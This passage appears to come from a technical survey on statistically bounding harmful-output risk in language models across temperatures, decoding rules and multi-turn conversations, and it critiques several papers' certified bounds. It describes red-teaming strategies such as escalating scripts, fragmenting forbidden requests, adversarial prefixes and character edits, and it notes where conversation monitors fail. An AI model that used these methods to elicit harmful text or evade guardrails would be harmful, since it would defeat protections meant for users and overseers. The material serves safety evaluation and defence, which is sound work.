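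Above temperature 1, the effects are larger and depend more on the judge. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested a version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 436 requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 1,200 from AILuminate. They sampled one answer per request with top-p at 0.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged both sets of answers. Each set also had a second judge: SORRY-Bench's own judge measured whether the SORRY-Bench answers fulfilled the requests, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the AILuminate answers.

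| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Claude | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Claude | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 14.7% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 12.2% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 15.6% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 5.7% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 7.5% |

The model was most dangerous at temperature 1.3 according to the Claude judge and at 1.0 according to SORRY-Bench's own judge, while the risk measured by Llama Guard 2 was still rising at 1.6. Latif and colleagues attribute the SORRY-Bench judge's score of zero at 1.6 to degenerate output. If no SORRY-Bench answer at that temperature fulfilled its request, the 5.7% that the Claude judge labeled unsafe probably includes a good deal of garbled text.

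The same study found no clear difference between truncation methods. At temperature 1, the Claude judge flagged 3.4% of SORRY-Bench answers with top-p, 4.1% with top-k at 50, and 3.0% with min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the most probable one. Two greedy runs of the same model gave 3.9% and 3.0%, so variation between runs could explain all of the differences between methods.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models at temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal, and drew ten samples of up to 128 tokens at each temperature. On average, 91.9% of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals under sampling at temperature 2. For Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, the figure was 99.7% at temperature 1, 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2, so most of the drop came between 1.5 and 2.

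Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding had at least one coherent non-refusal among ten samples at temperature 2. If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of being lost, the figure would be about 57%. The lost refusals must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts, or many of them became garbled text, which Howard and colleagues count as lost refusals but not as coherent non-refusals. A non-refusal may also be harmless, particularly if the prompt was harmless. When the greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

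These results depend on truncation settings that keep the text readable. With its default top-p of 0.9, Llama 3.1 produced degenerate text in 70.5% of answers at temperature 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2. Howard and colleagues therefore switched that model to a stricter truncation rule. Better truncation makes high temperatures useful for ordinary writing, but it also keeps harmful answers coherent enough to cause harm.

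One proposed method generates a greedy opening first. If the opening matches a known refusal, the software returns the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples as usual. This method kept 98.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2 and raised the median delay for other prompts by 2% to 4%. It does not help when the greedy answer is already harmful.

Reasoning models with extra safety training may be more sensitive to temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts generally succeeded more often against two such models as temperature, top-p and top-k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one benchmark the success rate rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

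### What else the state must hold

Some features of deployed systems change the transition probabilities without requiring a larger state. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and the prefix records which ones those are. The chain on prefixes therefore stays exact as long as the calculation uses the penalised probabilities. Two of the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested ship with such a penalty by default. A filter that reads each prefix and stops the answer by a fixed rule also keeps the chain exact.

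Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft tokens and a large one to accept or reject them. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own output, so any bound for ordinary sampling still applies. Under the two-stage method of Howard and colleagues, the visible prefixes also form a Markov chain, provided the greedy opening is the same every time, because the prompt then determines whether the software samples.

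When a model uses hidden reasoning, the next visible token depends on tokens the user can't see, so the visible text alone is not a Markov state. Adding the hidden tokens to the state makes the chain exact again, and the judge can still label only the visible text. Only someone with access to the hidden tokens, such as the developer, can run this calculation.

Tool results bring in text that the model didn't generate. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the state of an AI agent as its goal, the conversation, any memory or retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment, which includes files, databases and the time. Once a search result is in the prefix, the model's next-token probabilities are still exact, but they don't include the probability of getting that result, which depends on the outside world. For example, if a customer-service agent issues a refund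 and later checks the account, what it reads depends on a database that other people may have changed in the meantime. A bound on such an agent needs either a model of the environment or a worst-case assumption about what the tools return.

Choosing among several finished drafts breaks token-by-token analysis. If the software generates eight answers and shows the one with the highest score, the first token of the chosen answer depends on all eight finished drafts. One can still define next-token probabilities for the chosen answers, but they differ from the network's, and computing them would require averaging over all possible sets of drafts.

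If each of the eight drafts is independently harmful with probability h, the one chosen as the final answer is still harmful with probability at most 1 − (1 − h)^8, because at least one draft must be harmful. The probability is at least h^8, because the system must choose a harmful draft if all eight are harmful. For h = 0.01, the risk can be anywhere from 10^-16 to about 0.077, depending on whether the scoring rule favours harmless or harmful drafts. Sampling the system's final answers avoids the need to know the scoring rule's effect, because the binomial bound doesn't depend on how the system produced them.

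The effect of filtering finished answers depends on what the software does with the ones that are flagged. If it replaces every flagged answer with a fixed message, the chain is unchanged until the last step, and the risk is h times the share of harmful answers that the filter misses. If it generates a new answer instead, the distribution of the final text also depends on which complete answers the filter flags, so the network's token probabilities no longer describe it directly.

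Numerical variation is harder to include in the state. A service processes many users' requests in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal note that the composition of a batch can slightly change the token probabilities. An exact chain would therefore have to include other people's requests in its state. When the model samples, it is better to use the perturbation bound. If rounding shifts the distribution by at most 10^-6 at each step, h changes by at most 0.001 over 1,000 tokens.

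Greedy decoding has no such protection, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly equally likely tokens and change the rest of the answer. Larsen found that five greedy runs gave identical text for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. In the two greedy runs of Latif and colleagues, 63% of the SORRY-Bench answers and 55% of the AILuminate answers were identical. On real hardware, h under greedy decoding can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1. Some of the changed labels come from the judge instead, since Larsen found mixed verdicts on nine Qwen requests whose five answers were identical.

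The random number generator's seed determines the entire answer when the weights, prompt, decoding rule and numerical conditions are fixed. If a service reuses one seed, a thousand identical requests may all produce the same answer, and a bound that treats those answers as independent samples is invalid.

Outside evaluators may not know which decoding rule a model is using. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) set the temperature to 0 where it could, but some commercial models did not expose that setting, so the evaluation used their defaults. A bound measured on such a model applies to the settings the provider was using at the time, which the provider can change without notice.

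## Bounding risk when the user's questions follow a random process

In a conversation, the user writes text between the model's answers, and the model's weights and decoding rule don't determine the probability of that text. The chain on prefixes then lacks some of its transition probabilities, so the hitting probability is undefined until we specify how the user behaves.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability 0.05 and refuses otherwise. If the user gives up after one refusal, the hitting probability is 0.05. If the user makes the request up to ten times and the probability stays the same on each attempt, the hitting probability is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40.

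Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write a model's total risk as a sum over users, conversations and outputs:

Σ P(user) × P(conversation | user) × P(output | conversation, user) × harm(output).

They consider this sum practically impossible to estimate because users and conversations vary so widely and representative data are hard to obtain. Angell and colleagues also note that extending their importance sampling to several turns would require a model of how users respond to the answers.

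### Fixed scripts

The simplest way to specify the user is to write the questions in advance. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn medical scripts. In the first turn, the user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for medication advice. The next two turns are follow-up questions. An answer counted as unsafe if it made the plan easier to carry out, for example by giving a dose. Answers were unsafe 26.4% of the time at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer.

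The last figure can't be calculated from the three separate rates. By the union bound, the chance of harm in at least one turn is at most the sum of the chances for each turn. *TRACE* (2026) uses this bound to show how small risks per turn can add up, but here the sum is 142%, so the bound is useless. Treating the turns as independent gives 87%, which is too high because unsafe answers cluster in the same conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found similar clustering with a simulated user. When a model's first answer violated one of the benchmark's requirements, about 68% of its answers at each of the next three turns did too.

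The hazard also changed from turn to turn. In the medical conversations, 26.4% of first answers were unsafe. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first answer, 54% turned unsafe at the second turn, and of the 1,350 still safe after that, 17% turned unsafe at the third. The first-turn rate was not enough to predict the later two. It also didn't always rank the models correctly for later turns. In four of the 28 pairs of models, the model with the lower first-turn rate was more likely to turn unsafe after a safe first answer.

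### A random walk over related questions

A script covers only one sequence of questions per scenario. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) instead use a random process to choose the questions, and bound the probability that the resulting conversation contains a harmful answer.

The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark, 28 of them about chemical and biological threats and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100 of them. These questions form a graph. A small language model measures how similar two questions are in meaning, and an edge joins them if the score is between 0.4 and 0.8, so connected questions are related without being near-copies.

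The simulated user's state consists of the current question and the set of questions already used. The user never repeats a question, so without this set the state would not determine which questions remain, and the process would not be Markov. A five-question conversation can follow up to about nine billion sequences.

If no unused question can follow the current one, the process enters an absorbing terminal state. Reaching this state means only that the user has run out of questions, not that the conversation is safe or harmful. Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities so that only full-length conversations count. This makes questions that lead to dead ends less likely, much as conditioning on harm changed the model's token probabilities in importance sampling.

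The bound applies to the probability that at least one of the n answers is harmful, which is a hitting probability with a horizon of n turns. The judge returns 1 for each answer that reveals the harmful goal.

Wang and colleagues define three kinds of simulated user. One of these, the random user, picks each question uniformly from those not yet used. Wang and colleagues describe these choices as independent, although the ban on repeats makes them slightly dependent. In the main experiments, this user also puts an adversarial prefix before each question with probability 0.2, so about two-thirds of five-question conversations contain at least one prefix.

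The path user asks questions that are connected in the graph, so each one is related to the one before. The process picks the last question first, then follows edges back to the first. In one version the last question can be any of the 100, and in the other it must be closely related to the harmful goal.

The adaptive user reacts to refusals. After the model answers a question, unused neighbours at least as close to the harmful goal get a weight of 2.5, and the others get 1. After a refusal, the weights swap. With three neighbours closer to the goal and five farther away, the user moves closer with probability 0.60 after an answer and 0.19 after a refusal. In the experiments, gpt-oss-120b refused about 20% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 about 15%, so this user mostly moved towards the goal.

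The formula for the adaptive user assumes that whether the model refuses depends only on the current question. But a model may refuse a question in one conversation and answer it in another. If the user reacts to what the model did, the next question also depends on earlier answers, so the current question and the used set are no longer a complete state.

### Results for six models

The experiments covered six models released in 2024 and 2025. For each goal and each way of choosing questions, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations of five questions, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 cybercrime goals.

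| Model | Random, with prefixes | Adaptive | Path, any ending | Path ending near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.721–0.935 | 0.543–0.813 | 0.472–0.753 | 0.543–0.813 |
| Mistral Large | 0.652–0.892 | 0.565–0.830 | 0.403–0.691 | 0.533–0.805 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.374–0.663 | 0.393–0.682 | 0.264–0.548 | 0.432–0.718 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.086–0.314 | 0.318–0.607 | 0.229–0.508 | 0.309–0.597 |
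| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.123–0.371 | 0.195–0.467 |
| Nova Premier | 0.000–0.071 | 0.000–0.071 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.001–0.106 |

The paper's headline figure is a certified lower bound as high as 70% for the worst model. This refers to DeepSeek-R1's bound of 0.721, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. The figure is the median of 40 separate bounds, so it describes a typical cybercrime goal and is not a confidence bound for any particular one.

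Wang and colleagues rank Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest models, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 as the riskiest. They attribute the low figures for Nova Premier, an Amazon model, largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is wide, but finer comparisons depend on the simulated user. For chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large have the same median lower bound of 0.554 with the random user. With the adaptive user, the median lower bound is 0.452 for Mistral Large and 0.212 for DeepSeek-R1.

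The choice of user also changes how safe a single model looks. Claude Sonnet 4's median lower bound for cybercrime is 0.028 with the random user and 0.195 with paths that end near the goal, while DeepSeek-R1's is highest with the random user. Only the random user adds adversarial prefixes, so the table can't separate the effect of the prefixes from that of asking related questions.

Fifty conversations are enough to show that a risk is high, but too few to show that it is low. Even if none of them is harmful, the upper bound on the risk is 0.071, or about one conversation in 14.

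Wang and colleagues also conclude that tests of single questions substantially underestimate the risk. They asked each of the 100 questions on its own and recorded the share that produced harm. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded this share by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 pairings of a goal with a simulated user. But a conversation of five questions is more likely to produce harm than a single question even when earlier turns have no effect. If each question has a 20% chance of producing harm, the conversation has a 67% chance.

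In a fairer comparison, with fixed sequences of five questions, the lower bound was higher by the same margin in only 22 of the 160 cases. This test is demanding because, with 50 conversations, the lower bound can be about 14 percentage points below the observed share. The paper also gives examples in which a model refused a question asked on its own but answered it during a conversation, so context affects whether a model answers at least some of the time.

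In a separate test on one goal, the bounds generally rose with the number of questions for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, but changed little for gpt-oss and Mistral. *SafeMT* (2025) also reports more harmful responses in longer dialogues for models that take images as well as text.

### What the certificate assumes

Each simulated conversation is a single trial with two possible outcomes, harmful or harmless. If the trials are independent and come from the same distribution, the number of harmful ones is binomial, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid. The five answers within a conversation may depend on each other in any way, because together they produce only one outcome.

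This argument does not use the Markov property. The Markov process describes only how the simulated user chooses questions, so the model can use the entire conversation when it answers. The interval therefore remains valid even though the adaptive user's state is incomplete. Wang and colleagues say that a second language model could rewrite the questions as the conversation develops, provided it is treated as part of the random process. *Lumos* (2025) extends the approach to arbitrary question graphs and other ways of generating conversations, again using independent samples of whole conversations.

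The trials must not influence one another, so each trial needs a fresh account if the product carries information from one chat to the next.

The interval holds for the questions, selection probabilities, model settings and judge that produced it. As with decoding rules, widening it by d at each end would make it valid for another distribution of conversations at total variation distance d. But real users write their own messages, so their conversations hardly overlap with sequences drawn from 100 prepared questions. The distance is therefore close to 1, and the widened interval covers every probability from 0 to 1.

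The interval's lower bound also applies to a deliberate attacker with access to the same questions and prefixes. Such an attacker could imitate the simulated user, so the best possible attack succeeds at least as often. The upper bound does not apply, because one sequence in nine billion might succeed every time, and 50 random conversations would almost certainly miss it.

### Harm spread over several answers

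The judge in these experiments checks whether any single answer reveals the harmful goal, so it would miss a conversation in which five answers look harmless separately but together form a dangerous procedure. The statistical method could cover such cases unchanged if the judge read the whole transcript.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this problem conversational risk accumulation. They define it as a case where the conversation as a whole violates a policy, every turn on its own scores below the alarm threshold, and a score that takes the history into account exceeds its threshold.

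The researchers built 1,200 artificial conversations of eight user turns each, half harmful and half harmless on matching topics. The equal lengths prevent a detector from succeeding by counting turns. The harmful conversations were of three types: fragmentation, where the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts; conditioning, where the user gradually makes the model more compliant; and aggregation, where the user collects minor facts that together expose someone's private information.

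The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 240 test conversations, scoring each conversation by its highest single-turn score gave 0.55. A small neural network that tracked several signals through the conversation gave 0.99, and GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript gave 1.00.

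The overall AUROC of 0.55 is weaker evidence against single-turn scores than it appears. The score measured how far the conversation had drifted from its opening topic, not how harmful a turn was, so it already used some history. It also worked almost perfectly on fragmentation and conditioning, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. For aggregation, the AUROC was 0.00, so every harmless conversation scored higher than every harmful one. The overall figure combines these opposite results. None of the baselines was a harm classifier that read one turn at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a classifier would miss.

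The trained network also relied partly on the wording of the templates. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them and the researchers retrained the network, its AUROC fell to 0.83, while the full-transcript judge stayed at 1.00. When the researchers left one type out of training on the original data and tested the network on that type, it scored 1.00 on conditioning but only 0.45 on fragmentation and 0.00 on aggregation. The full-transcript result is therefore the better evidence that the whole conversation contains the necessary information. It does not show how common such conversations are, because the researchers chose to make half of the benchmark harmful.

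### Forecasting harm before it appears

Reading the full transcript may come too late if the latest answer has already completed the harm. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, a model trained to predict when a conversation will first become harmful. After each turn, RECAST outputs the probabilities that the conversation will first become harmful in exactly one, two or three turns, and the probability that it won't within three. The first three probabilities add up to an estimate of the hitting probability with a horizon of three turns.

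The training data contained 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations in seven risk categories. The harmful ones came from public collections of multi-turn attacks, and the researchers inserted extra turns to make them longer. They created the harmless ones by using language models to rewrite attacks, keeping the topic and terminology similar but making the outcome safe.

RECAST gave a warning before the first harmful turn in 88.3% of harmful conversations, on average 2.41 turns ahead. It also raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless ones. In conversations of at least eight turns, it caught 93.2% of the harmful ones, but the false-alarm rate rose to 19.3%. Half the conversations in the data are harmful, so the warnings would be less reliable in ordinary use, where harm is presumably rarer. If one conversation in 1,000 were heading towards harm, only about 0.7% of the conversations that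 triggered a warning would be harmful.

Two conversations with an identical latest turn can carry very different risks. In a single example that the researchers selected, a conversation about vehicle security, the estimated risk was at most 0.11 during the first four turns and jumped to 0.85 at the fifth. When the researchers removed the third turn and left the fifth unchanged, the estimate at the fifth fell to 0.004. Removing the first turn instead lowered it only to 0.72. A score based only on the fifth turn would have been the same in all three cases.

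RECAST also depends on assumptions about the user, but it learns them from data. The chance of harm within three turns depends on what the user writes next, and the training conversations determine which continuations count as likely in the forecast. Lin and colleagues tested this by ending conversations at the first warning. For two attack methods in the training data, the average success rate fell from 62.2% to 36.6%, a relative reduction of 41%. For two methods left out of training, it fell from 80.8% to 55.3%, a relative reduction of 32%.

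## Bounding safety turn by turn against an adversarial user

A user who picks questions at random may never find the conversation most likely to produce harmful text. A bound that covers a determined user has to hold for every choice of messages, including choices that depend on the model's earlier answers.

The simplest bound assumes that at every turn the model's answer is safe with probability at least p, whatever the user writes and whatever happened before. Then k turns are all safe with probability at least p^k. The turns don't have to be independent, because the probability is a product of conditional factors, one per turn and each at least p, as with the hazards of single tokens.

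With p = 0.95, the bound is 0.60 at 10 turns, 0.36 at 20 and 0.08 at 50. It stays above 0.90 for only two turns.

If the turns are independent and each is safe with probability exactly p, every factor equals p and the bound is exact. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, which ignores the conversation entirely, to prove that no better bound holds for all systems. Other models with the same p can be much safer. A model that fails 5% of the time at the first turn and never afterwards stays safe with probability 0.95 at any length, but its bound at 50 turns is 0.08.

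In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, multiplying the observed safe rates of the three turns gives the share of conversations that were safe throughout, 28%. Cubing the lowest rate, 46%, gives only 10%. Statisticians call the product of observed rates a Kaplan–Meier estimate, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it to compare models over dialogues of up to ten turns. The estimate describes only the users in the test, and a more determined user could lower the share of safe conversations.

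### A user who plans ahead

An adversarial user can sometimes raise the total probability of harm by starting with a message that is less likely to produce harm immediately. Suppose the model starts in a guarded state, where a direct request produces harm with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. An innocent-looking lead-in produces harm with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves the model to a relaxed state, where a direct request produces harm with probability 0.40. Two direct requests produce harm with probability 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. A lead-in followed by a direct request produces harm with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.41.

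The recursion for h finds this plan if the risk at each state is set to the largest expected risk that any allowed message leads to. In *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025) study chains in which each state has a set of possible transition distributions instead of one. The highest hitting probability over those distributions is the best result that a user trying to reach the harmful set could achieve. Working backwards from the last turn gives this probability when the number of turns is fixed. Without a limit on turns, the equation can have several solutions, and the true risk is the smallest.

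If the state records everything that affects the next answer, a user gains nothing by also reacting to the earlier history. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) cites a theorem by Krak and colleagues to this effect. The theorem requires that the user's choice at one state not affect which choices are available at another. If a user may send only three adversarial messages, for example, the state must include how many are left.

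In the example, the lowest safety at any state is 0.60, so the product bound for two turns is 0.36. The true worst case is 0.59. Someone who tested only opening questions would set p to 0.95 and calculate 0.90, which is not a valid bound.

### Conversations as points in space

Real conversations have far too many states for this calculation, so Liu and colleagues represent the dialogue so far as a point in an embedding space. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get nearby points. Part of the space is safe and the rest is unsafe. The safety margin is the distance from the current point to the nearest unsafe one. At each turn, the user sees the current point and can send any message within a set number of character edits of a reference message. Liu and colleagues aim to bound the lowest probability, over all such users, that the conversation stays in the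 safe region for k turns.

They then divide the safe region into modes, which are clusters of similar conversations. Each mode has a staying rate, the lowest probability that the next point is safe and in the same mode. Each possible move between modes also has a rate, the lowest probability that such a turn is safe. The bound is the smallest product of rates along any path through the modes. If modes overlap, they divide the bound by the largest number of modes that share a point.

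Tracking the mode can tighten the bound. In the example, the lowest safety is 0.95 while the model is on its guard and 0.60 once it has relaxed. Every conversation starts on guard, so two turns are safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, close to the true 0.59. But the user can keep the model relaxed from then on, so tracking the mode improves the bound only for the first turn. Over ten turns, the bound rises from 0.006 to just under 0.010.

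The other part of the framework is persistence. A system is persistent with parameters a and b if, from every safe point and against every allowed user, there is a probability of at least b that the next point is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − a of the margin. So k turns are safe with probability at least b^k. The combined bound multiplies b^k by the staying rate divided by b for each turn within a mode, and by the moving rate for each move.

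### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues tested six older models with 150 harmful prompts. They found four modes by clustering 500 ordinary safe conversations, and allowed up to five character edits per message. In one test, they made random edits at each turn. In a stronger test, they also followed a script that escalated from harmless questions to a harmful request. The table gives the certified lower bound on safety, the product bound, and the share of 100 conversations in which every turn was safe.

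| Model | Turns | Certified | p^k | Observed, random edits | Observed, escalating script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 66% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 49% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 38% | 28% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 73% | 62% |

For the other four models, the certified figures at five turns ranged from 0.28 to 0.51, and observed safety under the escalating script ranged from 46% to 74%.

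Newer models do much better in at least some similar tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of multi-turn conversations in which a simulated user sought help with election abuses, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5. Those tests cover only one topic and don't guarantee how the model would respond to the worst user.

Observed safety was above the certified figure in every case. A lower result would have shown that the bound was false, but these results don't confirm it, because any particular user should be no better at eliciting harmful text than the worst possible user. The scripted user was also weak, since its templates did not react to the model's answers. Liu and colleagues give the 95% intervals as at most ±5 percentage points, but 55 safe conversations out of 100 give an interval from about 45% to 65%, which is still well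 above the certified 0.36.

For conversations of more than five turns, the script adds harmless filler at the start. Even so, observed safety fell from 55% to 38% for LLaMA-2 and from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o when the length doubled to ten turns. This drop matches a risk of about 7% per filler turn for LLaMA-2 and 5% for GPT-4o. Small talk might make the models less careful later. The drop could also come from false alarms, because the default judge flags any answer that contains a listed phrase, such as "how to make", and no refusal.

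### Checking the bound against its own definitions

The persistence condition includes the requirement that the next point be safe. If the condition holds with probability at least b from every safe point and against every allowed user, then the next point is also safe with probability at least b. The lowest per-turn probability of safety, p, is therefore at least b, so b^k cannot exceed p^k. Liu and colleagues say that persistence improves on the product bound whenever b is greater than p, but under their definitions b cannot be greater than p.

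Their numerical illustration has this problem. With b = 0.98 and a target of 90% safety, persistence allows five turns, while the product bound with p = 0.90 allows one. But a system with b = 0.98 must have p of at least 0.98, so the product bound also allows five turns.

The size of the margin has no effect on b^k either. The proof requires only that the margin stay above zero. A margin would be useful if it limited how quickly a conversation could become unsafe. Suppose that from any safe point, one turn moves the conversation by at most a distance D with probability at least q. If the starting margin is greater than kD, the first k turns are safe with probability at least q^k. This bound can be higher than p^k, because p must also hold at points right beside the unsafe region, where even a small move may cross the boundary. Liu and colleagues use a limit on movement to derive persistence,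 but acknowledge that in many practical settings a turn can move the conversation too far for the result to give a useful guarantee.

The example for modes also mixes incompatible numbers. Over 20 turns, with a staying rate of 0.98, a moving rate of 0.7 and at most three moves, the mode bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. Liu and colleagues compare this with a product bound of 0.9^20, or about 0.12. But p is the worst case over all turns, including moves between modes, so p is at most 0.7 and the product bound is at most 0.7^20, or about 0.0008.

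This correction makes the mode bound look even better, but only because the example allows at most three moves. An adversarial user decides when to change the subject, and if the modes allow a move at every turn, the mode bound also falls to 0.7^20.

The combined bound can't improve on the mode bound. Dividing by b at every turn within a mode cancels most of b^k and leaves one factor of b for each move, so with m moves the combined bound is the mode bound multiplied by b^m, which is at most 1. Yet for LLaMA-2 at five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the mode bound, and the combined figure is also higher at the three longer lengths. The printed formulas can't give these results from the same rates.

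The printed algorithm would not produce 0.36 either. It gives a starting value of zero to every mode that does not contain the first point, then takes the minimum over all modes. When there are several separate modes, that minimum is always zero, so the algorithm would fall back on b^k, or 0.31. Excluding modes the conversation cannot yet have reached would fix this, and the program behind the published figures presumably does something similar.

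Only the product bound remains. Over five turns, it is 0.29 for LLaMA-2 and 0.44 for GPT-4o, and even these figures are valid only if p is the worst case.

### Averages in place of worst cases

For LLaMA-2, the estimates are b = 0.79 and p = 0.78, although b can't exceed p. Sampling error could easily explain the 0.01 difference. A more serious problem is that the estimates are based on averages, whereas the rates are defined as the lowest probabilities over every safe point and every allowed message. Liu and colleagues draw 100 edited prompts per mode and count the share of safe answers. For b they use the lower end of a confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error in the average but not for the gap between the average and the worst case.

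That gap can be large. A 60-letter message has about 5 × 10^13 versions that differ from it in exactly five letters. If one version in 1,000 always produces harm, the average safety is about 0.999, and 100 random samples will miss the harmful versions 90% of the time. But a user who finds one gets harmful text on the first turn, so the true p is zero.

If b is an average over the states that conversations visit, it can exceed p without contradiction. But b^k is then only an estimate of safety for the users in the test. It is exact if, at every turn, a fraction b of the conversations that have been safe so far stay safe. Otherwise it can be too high or too low.

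Suppose half of all conversations are always safe and the other half are safe with probability 0.6 at each turn. The average at the first turn is 0.8, and raising it to the fifth power predicts that 33% of conversations stay safe for five turns. The true figure is 54%, because the risky conversations fail early and the safe ones remain. The estimate is too high if users steer conversations towards riskier states, as in the example with the lead-in question.

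Measured failure patterns vary too much to assume a constant rate. In tests of older models, *SafeDialBench* (2025) found that safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then dropped sharply, so an average over the early turns would have been too optimistic. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured when agents gave in during a simulated wait of about 20 minutes without eating. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and peaked in the first few minutes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked early and rose again after minute 14. These results show that models can differ in the shape of the hazard as well as its size, although the test measured giving in to temptation rather than generating harmful text.

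*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied inconsistent answers rather than harmful ones, found that the effect of a sudden topic change on the hazard varied over the conversation. Gradual drift was associated with fewer failures. Using a separate rate for each turn would account for some of this variation, but the rates would still describe only the users in the test. Sampling whole conversations from those users gives a valid interval without multiplying per-turn rates.

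### Changes of characters and changes of meaning

Liu and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers only small character edits to the reference messages, such as misspellings. It does not cover a user who rephrases a request or approaches it from another direction. Even for small edits, certified safety falls quickly as more are allowed. For LLaMA-2 at five turns, it was 0.49 with three edits, 0.36 with five and 0.24 with seven.

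They suggest that the framework could cover changes of meaning, given a single-turn certificate for them. Such a certificate would probably give a much lower p. Angell and colleagues found a rewording that raised the risk of one request to 0.45. If the user can choose that wording, p is at most 0.55, and the product bound over five turns is at most about 0.05.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and picks its answer by majority vote. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025), this assumption rarely holds in practice. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never drops below 1.3%.

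Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead assume that an attack survives with a small probability, and calculate how many copies the vote needs to stop it with, say, 95% probability. With that guarantee at every turn, ten turns would be safe with probability at least about 0.60. But an average survival rate can mislead here as well. If 4% of attacks survive every change and the rest always fail, the average is 4%, but no number of copies will stop that 4%. The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, not to a model that answers the original prompt directly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave changes of meaning to future work.

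The bound also assumes that the point representing a conversation contains everything that affects the next answer, but the embedding model that Liu and colleagues use may not process the whole conversation. By default, it cuts off text after 256 word pieces, according to the model card quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. Unless Liu and colleagues changed that default, the point would stop moving after roughly 200 words, and every later turn would seem to stay in the same mode.

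Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the modes, which they build from clusters of safe conversations, may not cover the states that adversarial users reach. The theorem requires the modes to cover the entire safe region, but they set each mode's radius to contain 90% of the safe conversations in its cluster. Tran and colleagues describe a similar gap in BarrierSteer, where the learned classifier can label an internal state safe even though it leads to unsafe text.

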